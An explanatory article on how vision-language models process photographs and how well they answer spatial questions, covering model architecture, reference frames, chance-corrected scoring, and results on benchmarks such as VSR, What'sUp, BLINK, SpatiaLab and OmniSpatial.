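# Spatial reasoning about photographs in vision-language models, and how far the models use the picture

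## What does a vision-language model do with a picture, and what is a spatial question?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. One of its standard tasks is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a person's written question about a picture. Some questions are about what a thing is or what colour it is. Spatial questions are about where things are, which of them is nearer, which way they face, or how the scene would look from somewhere else. VLMs score well below people on many tests of spatial questions, and researchers disagree about how much of the score comes from the picture rather than the words around it.

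*SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), a set of spatial questions about everyday scenes, defines visual-spatial reasoning as the ability to perceive, represent and manipulate spatial relations among objects. More formally, the model has to infer from a picture and a question a set of relations between pairs of objects, such as "left of", "hides" or "supports".

For example, someone sitting at a desk photographs the laptop in front of them, with a cup beside it, and asks a VLM, "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" The cup is on the left in the photograph, so the answer is yes.

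### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*). The vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors. A small connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. The language backbone, an ordinary text model, receives the converted vectors along with the words of the question and writes the answer.

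A vision-language model first divides the photograph into a grid of patches. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, uses pictures of 896 × 896 pixels and patches of 14 × 14, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). This gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. Each patch is 588 numbers (196 pixels with three colour values each), which don't include its position in the photograph. A patch of white china from the left edge looks the same as one from the right edge, so the encoder also needs a code for each patch's position.

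The encoder is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, and its layers exchange information by a mechanism called attention. From each patch's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one patch's query with another patch's key gives a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the patch then takes in the weighted sum of all the values:

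Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all patches, and d is the length of a key vector. After a couple of dozen such layers, the vector for the patch showing a bit of white china can hold information about the whole cup and the dark flat object next to it.

The connector usually shortens this list, because every extra vector requires more computation in the backbone. Gemma 3 averages neighbouring patches down to a 16 × 16 grid, so each of its 256 vectors represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges blocks of 2 × 2 patches with a small two-layer network (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Most of the newer Gemma 4 models use blocks of 3 × 3, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a picture of 72 patches that reaches the backbone as 8 vectors. A laptop fills many such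 blocks, but two small objects side by side may share one, and then a single vector has to encode their order.

According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, the picture's vectors then go into the backbone's input just as word vectors do. The picture normally comes first and the question after it. Attention in the backbone runs only from later items to earlier ones, so the words of the question can draw on the picture, but the picture's vectors are the same whether the question is about the cup or the wallpaper. The vector for "cup" produces a query, the picture's vectors supply keys and values, and if training has gone well, the largest attention weights fall on the patches where the cup is.

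The last layer gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. For a yes-or-no question, a tester can use just the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two and count a result above one half as a yes.

The model has to preserve position through all of these steps. Position starts as the location of some pixels in a grid and becomes a code attached to patches. The connector then blends neighbouring patches, the backbone receives the result as a sequence of items, and the model finally has to express the position as a word. The backbone has no access to the original pixels, so it cannot use them to recover information lost earlier. Liu and colleagues also found cases where the information was present in the backbone but did not reach the answer.

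Designs differ in how much position information they give the backbone. *Qwen-3D* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL gives each picture vector separate indices for time, height and width, while a word gets the same number for all three, so text positions reduce to an ordinary running count. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026), which locates objects in pictures, uses a running count for everything. It passes at most 1,024 vectors to the backbone, or 32 rows of 32 for a square picture. Reading row by row, the next vector to the right is one step later in the count and the vector directly below is 32 steps later, a number that changes with the picture's width. The backbone therefore needs the row length to compare the positions of a cup in row 20 and a laptop in row 12, unless the encoder's own position code reaches it intact.

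A few recent models drop the vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 takes patches of 48 × 48 pixels, converts each with a single matrix multiplication, and adds a code for its two coordinates. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, converts patches of 40 × 40 pixels with a four-layer network. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) calls the two the first large open models of this type to handle text, sound and pictures together. Without an encoder, the backbone has to relate the patches to each other.

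### What each training stage teaches

The backbone usually learns from text alone before it receives any picture. It learns grammar, facts and a lot about which things go together, such as that cups stand on desks and lamps hang from ceilings. This is the source of the language prior, which is what a model can guess from the wording of a question and general knowledge, without the picture.

The vision encoder is mostly trained separately. A common method, named after OpenAI's CLIP model, uses batches of pictures and captions to train the encoder to match each picture with its own caption. In their survey of the field, *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards the overall meaning of a picture and neglects fine spatial detail. The caption "A cup and a laptop on a desk", for instance, fits the photograph and its mirror image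 equally well.

The three parts are then trained to work together. Qwen3-VL's first stage trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word, or one picture vector), mostly from captions, visual knowledge and text in images. The second stage trains all three parts on roughly a trillion tokens, from a mixture that includes VQA and exercises in locating named objects. Two more stages, one of about a trillion tokens and one of about 100 billion, prepare the model for long documents and videos. The Qwen Team then trains it on worked examples with long written reasoning, on the outputs of stronger models, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones.

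Other developers train their models differently. Google DeepMind keeps Gemma 4's vision encoders frozen during pre-training, so the backbone can use only the spatial information the encoder already extracts. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained on a constant ratio of pictures to text throughout, whereas the conventional recipe adds pictures late. The model's successor, Kimi K3, has a vision encoder trained from scratch along with the backbone, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026).

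Brown and colleagues also explain that their model learns from its errors in predicting text, and that no error is measured on the picture's vectors themselves. Training therefore favours keeping the position of the cup only to the extent that some word in the training text depends on it.

### Kinds of spatial question

"Spatial reasoning" covers questions that make quite different demands. The desk and the room around it supply an example of each.

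| Type | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Relative position | Is the cup to the left of the laptop? |
| Depth and occlusion | Which object is partly hidden behind the laptop's screen? |
| Orientation | Does the laptop's screen face the window? |
| Size and distance | Would the cup fit under the shelf? |
| Change of viewpoint | For somebody sitting across the desk, on which side is the cup? |
| Navigation | Can I walk from the desk to the door without going round the sofa? |

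The first question is the easiest to answer from the picture alone, because a model can find the cup and the laptop and compare their columns in the grid. Most of the others depend on depth, which is lost when a scene is projected onto a flat photograph. A cup that looks small may be small or far away. Yu and colleagues note that a model has to infer distance from indirect cues such as the relative sizes of objects and the structure of the scene.

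Researchers have not agreed on a list of types of spatial question. Wasi and colleagues use six categories that largely match the table, but they include one for three-dimensional geometry and none for changes of viewpoint. Instead, about a sixth of their questions, spread across the categories, require mental rotation. Yu and colleagues sort tasks by how much reasoning they take. They treat orientation as basic perception because it concerns a single object. Relations and distances are one level up, and navigation is at the top, under planning. A model's "spatial score" therefore depends partly on how the test's makers drew up their list of types.

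The vocabulary for changes of viewpoint is the most confusing. *SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "perspective taking" for reasoning about how scenes and the relations between objects change when the viewpoint moves. Other papers use the terms "mental rotation" or "situated question answering". Yu and colleagues found that some papers call the camera's view "egocentric" and others call it "allocentric", although the two terms are supposed to be opposites.

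### When "left" has two correct answers

If a colleague takes a second photograph from the other side of the desk, the cup appears to the right of the laptop, although nobody has moved it. The question "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" now has two answers, both correct English. The answer is no if left is judged from the camera, and yes if it is judged by the laptop's own sides, where left is the side under the typist's left hand.

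The difference lies in the reference frame, the viewpoint from which words like "left" and "behind" get their meaning. An intrinsic frame uses an object's own sides. In a classic example from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt (1996), a ball is at a chair's left side wherever the speaker stands, because the chair has its own front, back, left and right. A relative frame starts from a viewer, who may be the photographer or someone in the scene. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, as in "the ball is north of the chair".

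Lee and colleagues use one picture of a ball, a car and a woman to show how much descriptions from different frames can differ. From the camera the ball is behind the car, from the woman's position it is to the left of the car, and from the car's own position it is to the right. When English speakers do not say which frame they are using, they tend to mean the camera's. Languages also differ in how they assign directions within the viewer's frame. Tamil, in their account, rotates the viewer's axes by 180 degrees, which swaps left and right as well as front and back.

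The intrinsic reading is not possible for an object without a front, such as a ball. It is possible for a laptop, which Lee and colleagues include among ten objects with a clear front, along with the car, the chair and the dog. A test can remove the ambiguity by beginning the question with "From the camera's viewpoint". If it does not, and its answer key assumes the camera's viewpoint, a model that judged by the laptop's own sides is marked wrong for a defensible answer.

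### Scores and input conditions

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, the accuracy to expect from random guessing: 50% for yes or no, 25% with four options, and close to nothing for free text. Chance-corrected accuracy puts different formats on one scale. With a for accuracy and c for chance level, both as fractions, it is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

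The corrected score is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model, and negative for a model that does worse than guessing. Suppose a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly. If each question had four options, its corrected score is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. If they were yes-or-no questions, it is (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.10. The raw accuracy is the same in both cases, but on yes-or-no questions it is only slightly better than guessing.

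The correction is most useful when a single test mixes formats. *SITE* (2025), a benchmark of spatial questions, adopted it because its questions have different numbers of options, and *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) then applied it to the multiple-choice questions of several benchmarks. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, computes it for each question and averages the results, so a right answer always counts 1, and a wrong one counts −1/3 with four options and −1 with two.

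The formula corrects only for random guessing. If 70% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" earns a corrected score of 0.40 without using the picture. Some testers therefore ask each multiple-choice question several times with the options in rotated order, which offsets a preference for, say, option A, but not the language prior.

To find out what the picture contributes, researchers vary the input and keep the question the same. Three of these input conditions come from SpatialEval, a benchmark that Wang, Ming and colleagues introduced in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (2024). The model gets the question with the picture (picture-only), with a written description of the scene instead of the picture (text-only), or with both (picture-plus-text).

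The no-image test gives the model only the question, without the picture or a description of it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) run two versions of the test in *Mirage*. In one, they tell the model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. In the other, they ask the question about the cup as if the photograph were attached.

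## How did the first tests on photographs separate spatial reasoning from object recognition?

A model that recognises a mug and a table can answer "Is the mug on the table?" correctly without using the mug's position, because mugs are usually on tables. A correct answer is therefore not evidence of spatial reasoning. Older tests also tended to mix several skills in one question. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) cite a question from GQA, a large set of VQA questions, that asks whether there are men to the left of the person holding the umbrella. A model that gets this wrong may have failed to recognise the men or the umbrella, or it may have failed to interpret "left". By their count, more than 92% of the questions in GQA's validation set mix skills like this.

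Computer-drawn scenes are easier to control than photographs, but they leave a lot out. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) point out in *Visual Spatial Reasoning* that objects in CLEVR, a set of drawn scenes of simple solids, can stand in only four relations (left, right, behind and in front of). The intrinsic reading of "left" also never arises with spheres. Between 2022 and 2024, three research groups built tests from photographs instead.

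### Visual Spatial Reasoning: one caption, two photographs

Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) consists of 10,972 captions, each paired with a photograph, and the model has to label each caption true or false. The photographs come from MS COCO, a collection of everyday pictures whose objects are outlined and named.

To write the captions, Liu and colleagues first picked two kinds of object at random, such as a cat and a laptop, and then two photographs that each contained exactly one cat and one laptop. They left out photographs in which either object was very small. A hired annotator saw both photographs and the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop", and had to fill the gap from a fixed list so that the caption was true of one photograph and false of the other, which produced one true item and one false item.

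The contrast stops annotators from writing "near" every time, because a relation that fits both photographs is no use. It also blocks two cheap strategies. Recognising the cat and the laptop does not help, since both photographs contain them. The wording of the caption gives little away either, since the same sentence is true once and false once. (The balance is not exact, because a later check removed about a seventh of the items.)

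The finished set uses 66 relations. Some concern position ("under", "left of"), some contact or containment ("touching", "inside"), some distance ("near", "far from") and some orientation ("facing", "parallel to"). In the later check, at least three more people labelled each item without seeing the original label. Liu and colleagues kept an item only if at least two thirds of these people agreed with the original label.

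Liu and colleagues also told annotators to accept a caption if it was true in either the viewer's reference frame or the object's own, so in one photograph a potted plant counts as both left and right of the same bench. They found that of the 616 true captions about left and right, 84% used the viewer's frame, 11% used the object's own, and 5% were true in both. A model that uses only the viewer's frame therefore gets about 11% of these captions wrong, even if it locates every object correctly.

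Two new annotators labelled 500 of the test items and were right 95.4% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.895 between these two and the original labels. Kappa measures agreement between people, corrected for chance. The value is high for a task with this much room for interpretation, partly because filtering had already removed the captions people disagreed about.

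The VSR dataset has two splits. In the random split, 70% of the items are for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. In the zero-shot split, no kind of object appears in more than one of these parts, so a model tested on dogs has not trained on any VSR caption about dogs.

| Model (2022) | Random split | Zero-shot split |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| ViLT | 69.3% | 63.0% |
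| CLIP, without training on VSR | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| VisualBERT | 55.2% | 51.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After correcting for chance, the best model has an accuracy of 0.40, compared with 0.91 for people. VisualBERT is the only one of the three trained models that doesn't explicitly encode position, which probably explains why it barely beats guessing.

The drop on the zero-shot split suggests that part of the score came from familiarity with particular objects. Accuracy fell most for words about distance, from nearly 75% to chance level. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way the meaning of "near" depends on the objects involved. For example, a person near an oven is much closer to it than a person near a train is to the train. Accuracy on captions about orientation was at about chance level even on the random split, and more training examples of a relation did not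 make a model better at it.

ViLT also struggled with captions about left and right, scoring 54.2%. When Liu and colleagues first trained it to identify which reference frame a true caption used, its score on these captions rose to 59.2%, even though it did badly at identifying the frame. Some of the difficulty was therefore in choosing the frame.

Recognizing the objects is not enough to answer a VSR item, but the two photographs paired with a caption still show different scenes, with different rooms, lighting and cats. A model trained on thousands of such items can learn to use clues unrelated to the spatial relation. VSR also scores each item separately, so a model that answers "true" for both photographs gets half the credit without detecting any difference between them.

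### What'sUp: the same objects, moved

Kamath and colleagues dealt with both problems by taking their own photographs. What'sUp has 820 of them, in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects from a fixed camera, and only the relation between them changes. In about half of the sets, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, two objects of similar size are on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other. For each photograph, the model must pick the correct caption from four that differ only in the preposition.

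Two photographs from such a set form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in only one respect. This prevents a model from scoring well by relying on where objects are usually placed. For example, a model that cannot detect the mug's position but has learned that mugs are usually on tables will pick "on", which is nearly always right for ordinary photographs. In What'sUp, the mug is on the table in one photograph out of four, so the same model would score 25%, which is the chance level. Any other fixed preference does no better, because every relation occurs equally often for every pair of objects. The background doesn't help either, because it hardly changes.

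A model can score well above chance on some spatial tests without seeing the pictures. Kamath and colleagues mention VALSE, an earlier test whose spatial items use ordinary photographs. GPT-1, a text-only model from 2018, scored 27 points above chance on those items.

Researchers tested 18 models on What'sUp and on two companion sets, COCO-spatial and GQA-spatial, which they drew from existing photographs. Each picture in the companion sets has two captions to choose from. Most of the models, including several versions of CLIP, score how well a caption fits a picture instead of writing an answer, and the highest-scoring caption counts as the model's choice.

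On What'sUp, which tests words such as "left" and "behind", the models scored between 24.1% and 47.8%, and people scored 100%. The best was BLIP-VQA, a BLIP model with further training on VQAv2. It came close to human scores on VQAv2, a popular general VQA test, but answered fewer than half of the What'sUp items correctly. The 56% that Kamath and colleagues highlight for this model is its average over all three sets, where guessing gives 41.7% and people score 98.8%.

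The sets of four also allow stricter scoring. For the pair score, a model has to be right on both photographs of an opposing pair, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it. For the set score it has to be right on all four. A guesser gets a pair right with probability 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%, and a whole set with probability 1/256. These are the results for the photographs with furniture:

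| | Single photographs | Opposing pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| XVLM 16M | 50.7% | 31.1% | 1.9% |
| BLIP-VQA | 57.8% | 44.2% | 1.9% |

CLIP does slightly better than guessing on single photographs and much worse on pairs. A model that gives the same one or two prepositions whatever the picture shows would score this way, and Kamath and colleagues found some models doing this. Each set contains two opposing pairs. BLIP-VQA scored 44.2% on pairs but only 1.9% on sets, so in about 85% of the sets it got one pair right and the other wrong. It may have learned "on" and "under" but not "left" and "right".

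Another experiment compares relations with a property that models do recognise. Kamath and colleagues took CLIP's vectors for the photographs and did arithmetic with them. If the vectors encode "on" and "under" in a general way, then

mug on table − mug under table + bowl under table

should land closest to the vector for the bowl on the table, rather than the bowl under it or beside it. It did so in 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP models. The researchers then edited the photographs so that the objects were red, yellow, green or blue, and ran the same calculation with colours. This worked in 61% of cases. When they simply asked for the right caption, the models got 100% of the colours and 31% of the prepositions. So the models could see the mug and name its colour, and had trouble only with where it was.

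### Why the models had not learned prepositions, and what failed to teach them

Kamath and colleagues looked for the cause in LAION-2B, a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web that other researchers had used to train open versions of CLIP. Only about 0.2% of the captions contain a common spatial preposition used in a spatial sense. "Under" appears often, but mostly in phrases like "under $25". "To the left of" appears in about five captions in a million.

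Captions that contain a preposition often do little to teach a model spatial relations. Some writers use "left" to mean the viewer's left, and others mean the left of a person in the picture. In other captions the preposition is easy to guess, as with a house above water. CLIP's training also does little to reward learning prepositions. Matching a picture to the right caption among some 32,000 may require telling a Bernese mountain dog from other dogs, but it almost never requires choosing between two captions that differ only in their preposition.

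If that diagnosis is right, there are some obvious remedies, and the researchers tried several:

- They corrected for captions that score highly with any picture, by subtracting a caption's average score over many unrelated pictures. The smaller CLIP model went from 31.0% to 30.0% on What'sUp.
- They replaced "behind" with "in the background", a wording CLIP knows better, since "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION's captions. On a choice between two captions, two CLIP models rose from an average of 52% to 67%. This did help, but the researchers found no other word like it.
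- They trained CLIP further on 300,000 examples, mostly made in the same way as the two companion sets. Its scores on those sets rose by 14.6 points on average, and its score on What'sUp fell by 4.3.
- They trained it on four million LAION captions that contain prepositions, which brought What'sUp to 33.1%.
- They repeated this with a false copy of every caption, in which the preposition was reversed. What'sUp ended up at 29.3%.

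The last attempt is the most informative, because it forces the model to tell the two prepositions apart. CLIP could not do this even on its training data. It narrowed thousands of captions down to the true one and its false copy, but could not consistently choose between them. Larger CLIP models and more data made no difference. A shortage of prepositions therefore does not fully explain the failure, at least for CLIP. Kamath and colleagues suspect that a model needs more detailed supervision, and note that XVLM, which did comparatively well, had trained on the locations of individual objects.

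What'sUp is deliberately narrow. It tests six spatial relations between two objects against a plain background, always from the viewer's perspective. It cannot show whether a model would judge such relations correctly in a cluttered room or from another viewpoint.

The best models have since solved this test and can now tell "left" from "right" in simple photographs. *Lost in Space?* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 99.5% for GPT-5 and 99.4% for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o, from 2024. An error rate of 0.5% is about four photographs out of 820, so GPT-5's set score must be around 98% or higher.

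Deng and colleagues also wrote questions about two objects in photographs of real rooms, with six possible relations. GPT-5 scored 87.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 76.0%, both far above the 17% expected by chance. But a near-perfect score on a bare tabletop does not fully transfer to real rooms, and high scorers can do much worse still on displays that contain no recognisable objects.

### BLINK: questions that a caption cannot answer

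Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, reasoned that if a good written description of a picture is enough to answer a question, the question tests recognition and language more than sight. They had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, describe each picture in detail, then gave the description to a text-only GPT-4 in place of the picture. The text-only model beat GPT-4V by 5.7 points on MMBench, a popular general test, but did no better than guessing on BLINK.

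BLINK has 3,807 multiple-choice questions in 14 tasks, most of them old problems from computer vision that people solve at a glance. Three of the tasks are spatial, and each has two options:

- **Spatial relation** reuses photographs from VSR and turns the captions into questions, such as "Is the cow ahead of the person?"
- **Relative depth** marks two points in a photograph with circles and asks which is closer to the camera.
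- **Multi-view reasoning** shows two frames from a video of an object and asks whether the camera moved to the left or to the right between them.

Object knowledge helps less in the depth and multi-view tasks than in VSR or What'sUp. The depth question names no objects, and both frames in the multi-view task show the same object, so recognizing it as a mug does not help a model answer the question about the camera.

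| Task | Test questions | People | GPT-4V | Best of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 143 | 98.3% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Relative depth | 124 | 99.2% | 58.9% | 64.5% |
| Multi-view reasoning | 133 | 92.5% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

Across all 14 tasks, GPT-4V scored 51.3%, compared with 95.7% for people and 38.1% for guessing. The human score on each task is the average of two coauthors' scores.

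The pictures contained the information needed for the tasks. On BLINK's development questions, a program built only to estimate depth scored 97.6% on the depth task, and one built to match points between pictures scored 90.2% on the multi-view task.

Each task has so few questions that the scores have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4V's 58.9% on depth runs from about 50% to 67%, and the interval for multi-view reasoning is similar, so neither result is clearly different from guessing.

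The circles that mark the points can themselves cause errors. Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's errors across all tasks, and in 20% of them the model had misjudged where a marked point was. Scores also changed with the size and colour of the circles. A model that judges depth well enough can therefore still answer a depth question wrongly because it misjudged where a circle was. It can also answer correctly without judging depth, because distant things tend to appear higher up in photographs. The spatial-relation task follows VSR in accepting either reference frame.

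### VSR's photographs and BLINK in 2026

BLINK's spatial-relation task is also the best guide to how current models would do on VSR. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports a score of 90.2% on this task for Qwen3-VL-235B (confidence interval 84.2% to 94.1%). In 2022 the best model reached 70% on VSR after training on thousands of VSR captions. The comparison is rough because BLINK uses only 143 of the VSR items, but the improvement is much too large to come from the choice of items. On relative depth, Qwen3-VL-235B scores 84.7% (confidence interval 77.3% to 90.0%), which is well above chance but still clearly below the two coauthors' score.

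The best models now score almost as well as people on BLINK as a whole. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Space-X* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 93.2% over the 14 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 89.5%, compared with 95.7% for people.

Some of the strongest models score below that average on the three spatial tasks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, scored the three tasks together, on 400 questions. GPT-6 Astra got 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 84.8%, and Tencent's Hy4 91.3%. The human scores from 2024, weighted in the same way, average about 97%.

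*Think3D* (2026) reports that smaller models do about as well as guessing on the multi-view task. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 47.4% and GPT-4.1-mini 49.6% on a question with two possible answers.

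## How far behind people are current models?

On the harder spatial tests of 2025 and 2026, the best models answer 55% to 61% of the questions correctly, and people answer 87% to 93%. Models have improved a great deal, but the gap has stayed about this size, partly because researchers write harder questions once models can answer the old ones. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which models were tested and whether they received a single photograph, several views of the same place, or a video.

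### SpatiaLab: cluttered single photographs

What'sUp shows two objects on a bare tabletop or next to a piece of furniture. Wasi and colleagues wanted cluttered pictures for SpatiaLab. They collected indoor and outdoor pictures from a broad web crawl, searches for particular scenes, and their own cameras. The average picture contains 21 objects in about three layers of depth, and 12 of the objects are partly hidden.

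SpatiaLab's questions are also more complex. A typical one links two relations, as in "A is left of B, which is behind C", and 56% of the questions also depend on a detail, such as a colour or pattern, that identifies the right object. A wrong answer can therefore come from a failure of either recognition or spatial reasoning, which Kamath and colleagues had tried to separate.

Trained annotators wrote about 1,500 questions, each in two versions, one with four options and one for a free-text answer. Reviewers first checked that a question made sense and belonged to its category. Independent annotators then checked the wording and the answer, and a final round settled the answer key. This left 1,400 questions in six categories. The table gives the best overall model in each format:

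| Category | Questions | InternVL3.5-72B, multiple choice | People, multiple choice | GPT-5-mini, free text | People, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 212 | 66.0% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
| Depth and occlusion | 259 | 57.1% | 74.1% | 34.8% | 50.2% |
| Orientation | 202 | 53.5% | 91.6% | 37.1% | 70.3% |
| Size and scale | 252 | 49.2% | 88.9% | 42.5% | 65.5% |
| Navigation | 237 | 54.9% | 87.8% | 37.1% | 62.9% |
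| 3D geometry | 238 | 50.0% | 93.7% | 45.4% | 73.5% |
| All | 1,400 | 54.93% | 87.57% | 40.93% | 64.93% |

On multiple-choice questions, the gap between people and models is widest on 3D geometry (44 points) and narrowest on depth and occlusion (17 points). The gap on depth and occlusion is small mostly because people find these questions much harder than the others. Models do best on relative position, as expected from the progress on What'sUp, but InternVL3.5-72B still gets a third of these questions wrong.

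On SpatiaLab's multiple-choice questions, InternVL3.5-72B, an open model, scores 54.93% and GPT-5-mini scores 54.29%, a difference of nine questions out of 1,400. Sampling error alone gives each score a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either way, so these scores don't show which model is better. The ranking is very different for free-text answers, where GPT-5-mini leads with 40.93% and InternVL3.5-72B gets 23.36%. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the free-text answers, and it agreed with the majority of human markers 88% of the time.

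Accuracy varies widely between narrower types of question, which average scores don't show. The best commercial models reached 86% on questions about how things are stacked but scored close to chance when comparing the sizes of two objects. Wasi and colleagues read through the wrong answers and found that models chose the wrong object in crowded scenes, relied on an object's usual size rather than its size in the picture, and missed thin or half-hidden parts. Errors were most frequent when a question required several cues at once, such as depth order and relative size.

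Two models trained specially for spatial tasks scored about the same as the small model they were built on. In multiple choice, SpaceThinker scored 40.6% and SpaceQwen 40.1%, compared with 41.4% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

These results cover models from 2024 and 2025, mostly not the strongest ones. The commercial models included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, but not the full GPT-5. SpatiaLab is therefore good evidence that cluttered photographs were hard for ordinary 2025 models, but weaker evidence about the best models today.

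### Simple relations and harder ones

By mid-2025 the best models had nearly solved the simpler tests. *OmniSpatial* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 90% on two of them, EmbSpatial-Bench and SpatialBot-Bench. EmbSpatial-Bench has about 3,600 questions about indoor scenes, generated from templates. SpatialBot-Bench has 360 handwritten questions on 200 pictures. Both mostly cover left and right, near and far, and counting.

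GPT-5 scored 59.9% on the *OmniSpatial* test, compared with 92.6% for people, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*. *OmniSpatial*, which introduced the test, had earlier reported 56.3% for o3 and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test has 1,533 handwritten questions of 50 types, with pictures from web searches, driving tests, published tests of spatial ability, and existing datasets. The questions use everyday wording, for example about which side the students are on if you are entering the classroom.

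The detailed scores show which questions are hard. These are o3's results on six of the ten groups:

| Group | o3 (2025) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective: the camera's own view | 77.1% | 22.6% |
| Handling objects | 71.9% | 24.9% |
| Locating things | 68.6% | 23.4% |
| Perspective: somebody else's view | 48.4% | 24.8% |
| Perspective: an imagined view | 48.2% | 25.8% |
| Geometric reasoning | 29.7% | 24.8% |

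The model did barely better than guessing on geometric reasoning, but that group's category draws on abstract puzzles about folding and rotating shapes, which have little to do with photographs. The three rows on perspective are more relevant. The model did fairly well when judging from the camera's position, but scored almost 30 points lower when judging from anywhere else.

*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between the old test and the new one. GPT-5.4 scored 82% on 50 questions sampled from EmbSpatial-Bench and 38% on 50 from OmniSpatial. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 90% and 26% to 52%, so the results confirm the contrast but are too imprecise to rank GPT-5.4 against o3.

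### GPT-5 on eight tests under the same rules

A model's scores on different tests are hard to compare because the tests differ in their instructions, number of answer options and marking. The *Holistic Evaluation* study of November 2025 addressed this with a common protocol named EASI. Every model received the same instruction to reason step by step, rely on the picture, never refuse, and put the final answer between fixed markers. A program then extracted the answer by fixed rules. The study ran 13 models, including GPT-5, on eight tests with about 24,000 questions.

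These are chance-corrected scores, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Test | Input | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | pictures and some videos | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SITE | pictures and videos | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| OmniSpatial | mostly single pictures | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| VSI-Bench (multiple choice only) | videos of rooms | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| MindCube-Tiny | a few views of a scene | 0.35 | 0.92 |
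| SpatialViz | pictures | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| STARE | pictures | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| MMSI-Bench | several pictures | 0.20 | 0.96 |

GPT-5 averages 0.43 across the tests, and people average 0.86. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model on every test except MindCube-Tiny, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.40. GPT-5 nearly ties with people on the tests at the top of the table, CoreCognition and SITE, but CoreCognition includes many questions that aren't spatial, and people did unusually badly on SITE.

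GPT-5's lowest score is on MMSI-Bench, where the model has to combine several pictures to answer each question. VSI-Bench and MindCube-Tiny require something similar, and GPT-5 trails people by more than half the scale on all three. The number of pictures doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since STARE is just as hard for GPT-5.

The study also sorts the questions into six abilities:

- **Measurement** means estimating real sizes and distances. GPT-5 was about as good as people at judging the size of objects and rooms in VSI-Bench.
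- **Spatial relations** between objects in one view were also close to human level, and above it on some of SITE's questions.
- **Perspective-taking**, or reasoning from another viewpoint, produced large gaps in 18 groups of questions, and gaps of up to 80 points within MMSI-Bench.
- **Mental reconstruction** means working out an object's full shape from a few views. On three-dimensional mental rotation, GPT-5 did worse than guessing. The best model's score was about 46 points higher when the rotation was flat.
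- **Deformation and assembly** covers folding, unfolding and fitting parts together, with gaps of 30 to over 50 points in SpatialViz.
- **Comprehensive reasoning** combines several of these abilities, often over a long sequence. On planning a route and recalling the order in which things appeared in a video, models trailed people by up to 68 points.

In one case from the study, GPT-5 correctly identified the visible blocks in a pile but did not infer that others had to be behind or beneath them. It was also good at estimating sizes, though its method may not require much geometry. In its written reasoning, the model typically named the objects, recalled how large such things usually are, and estimated from there.

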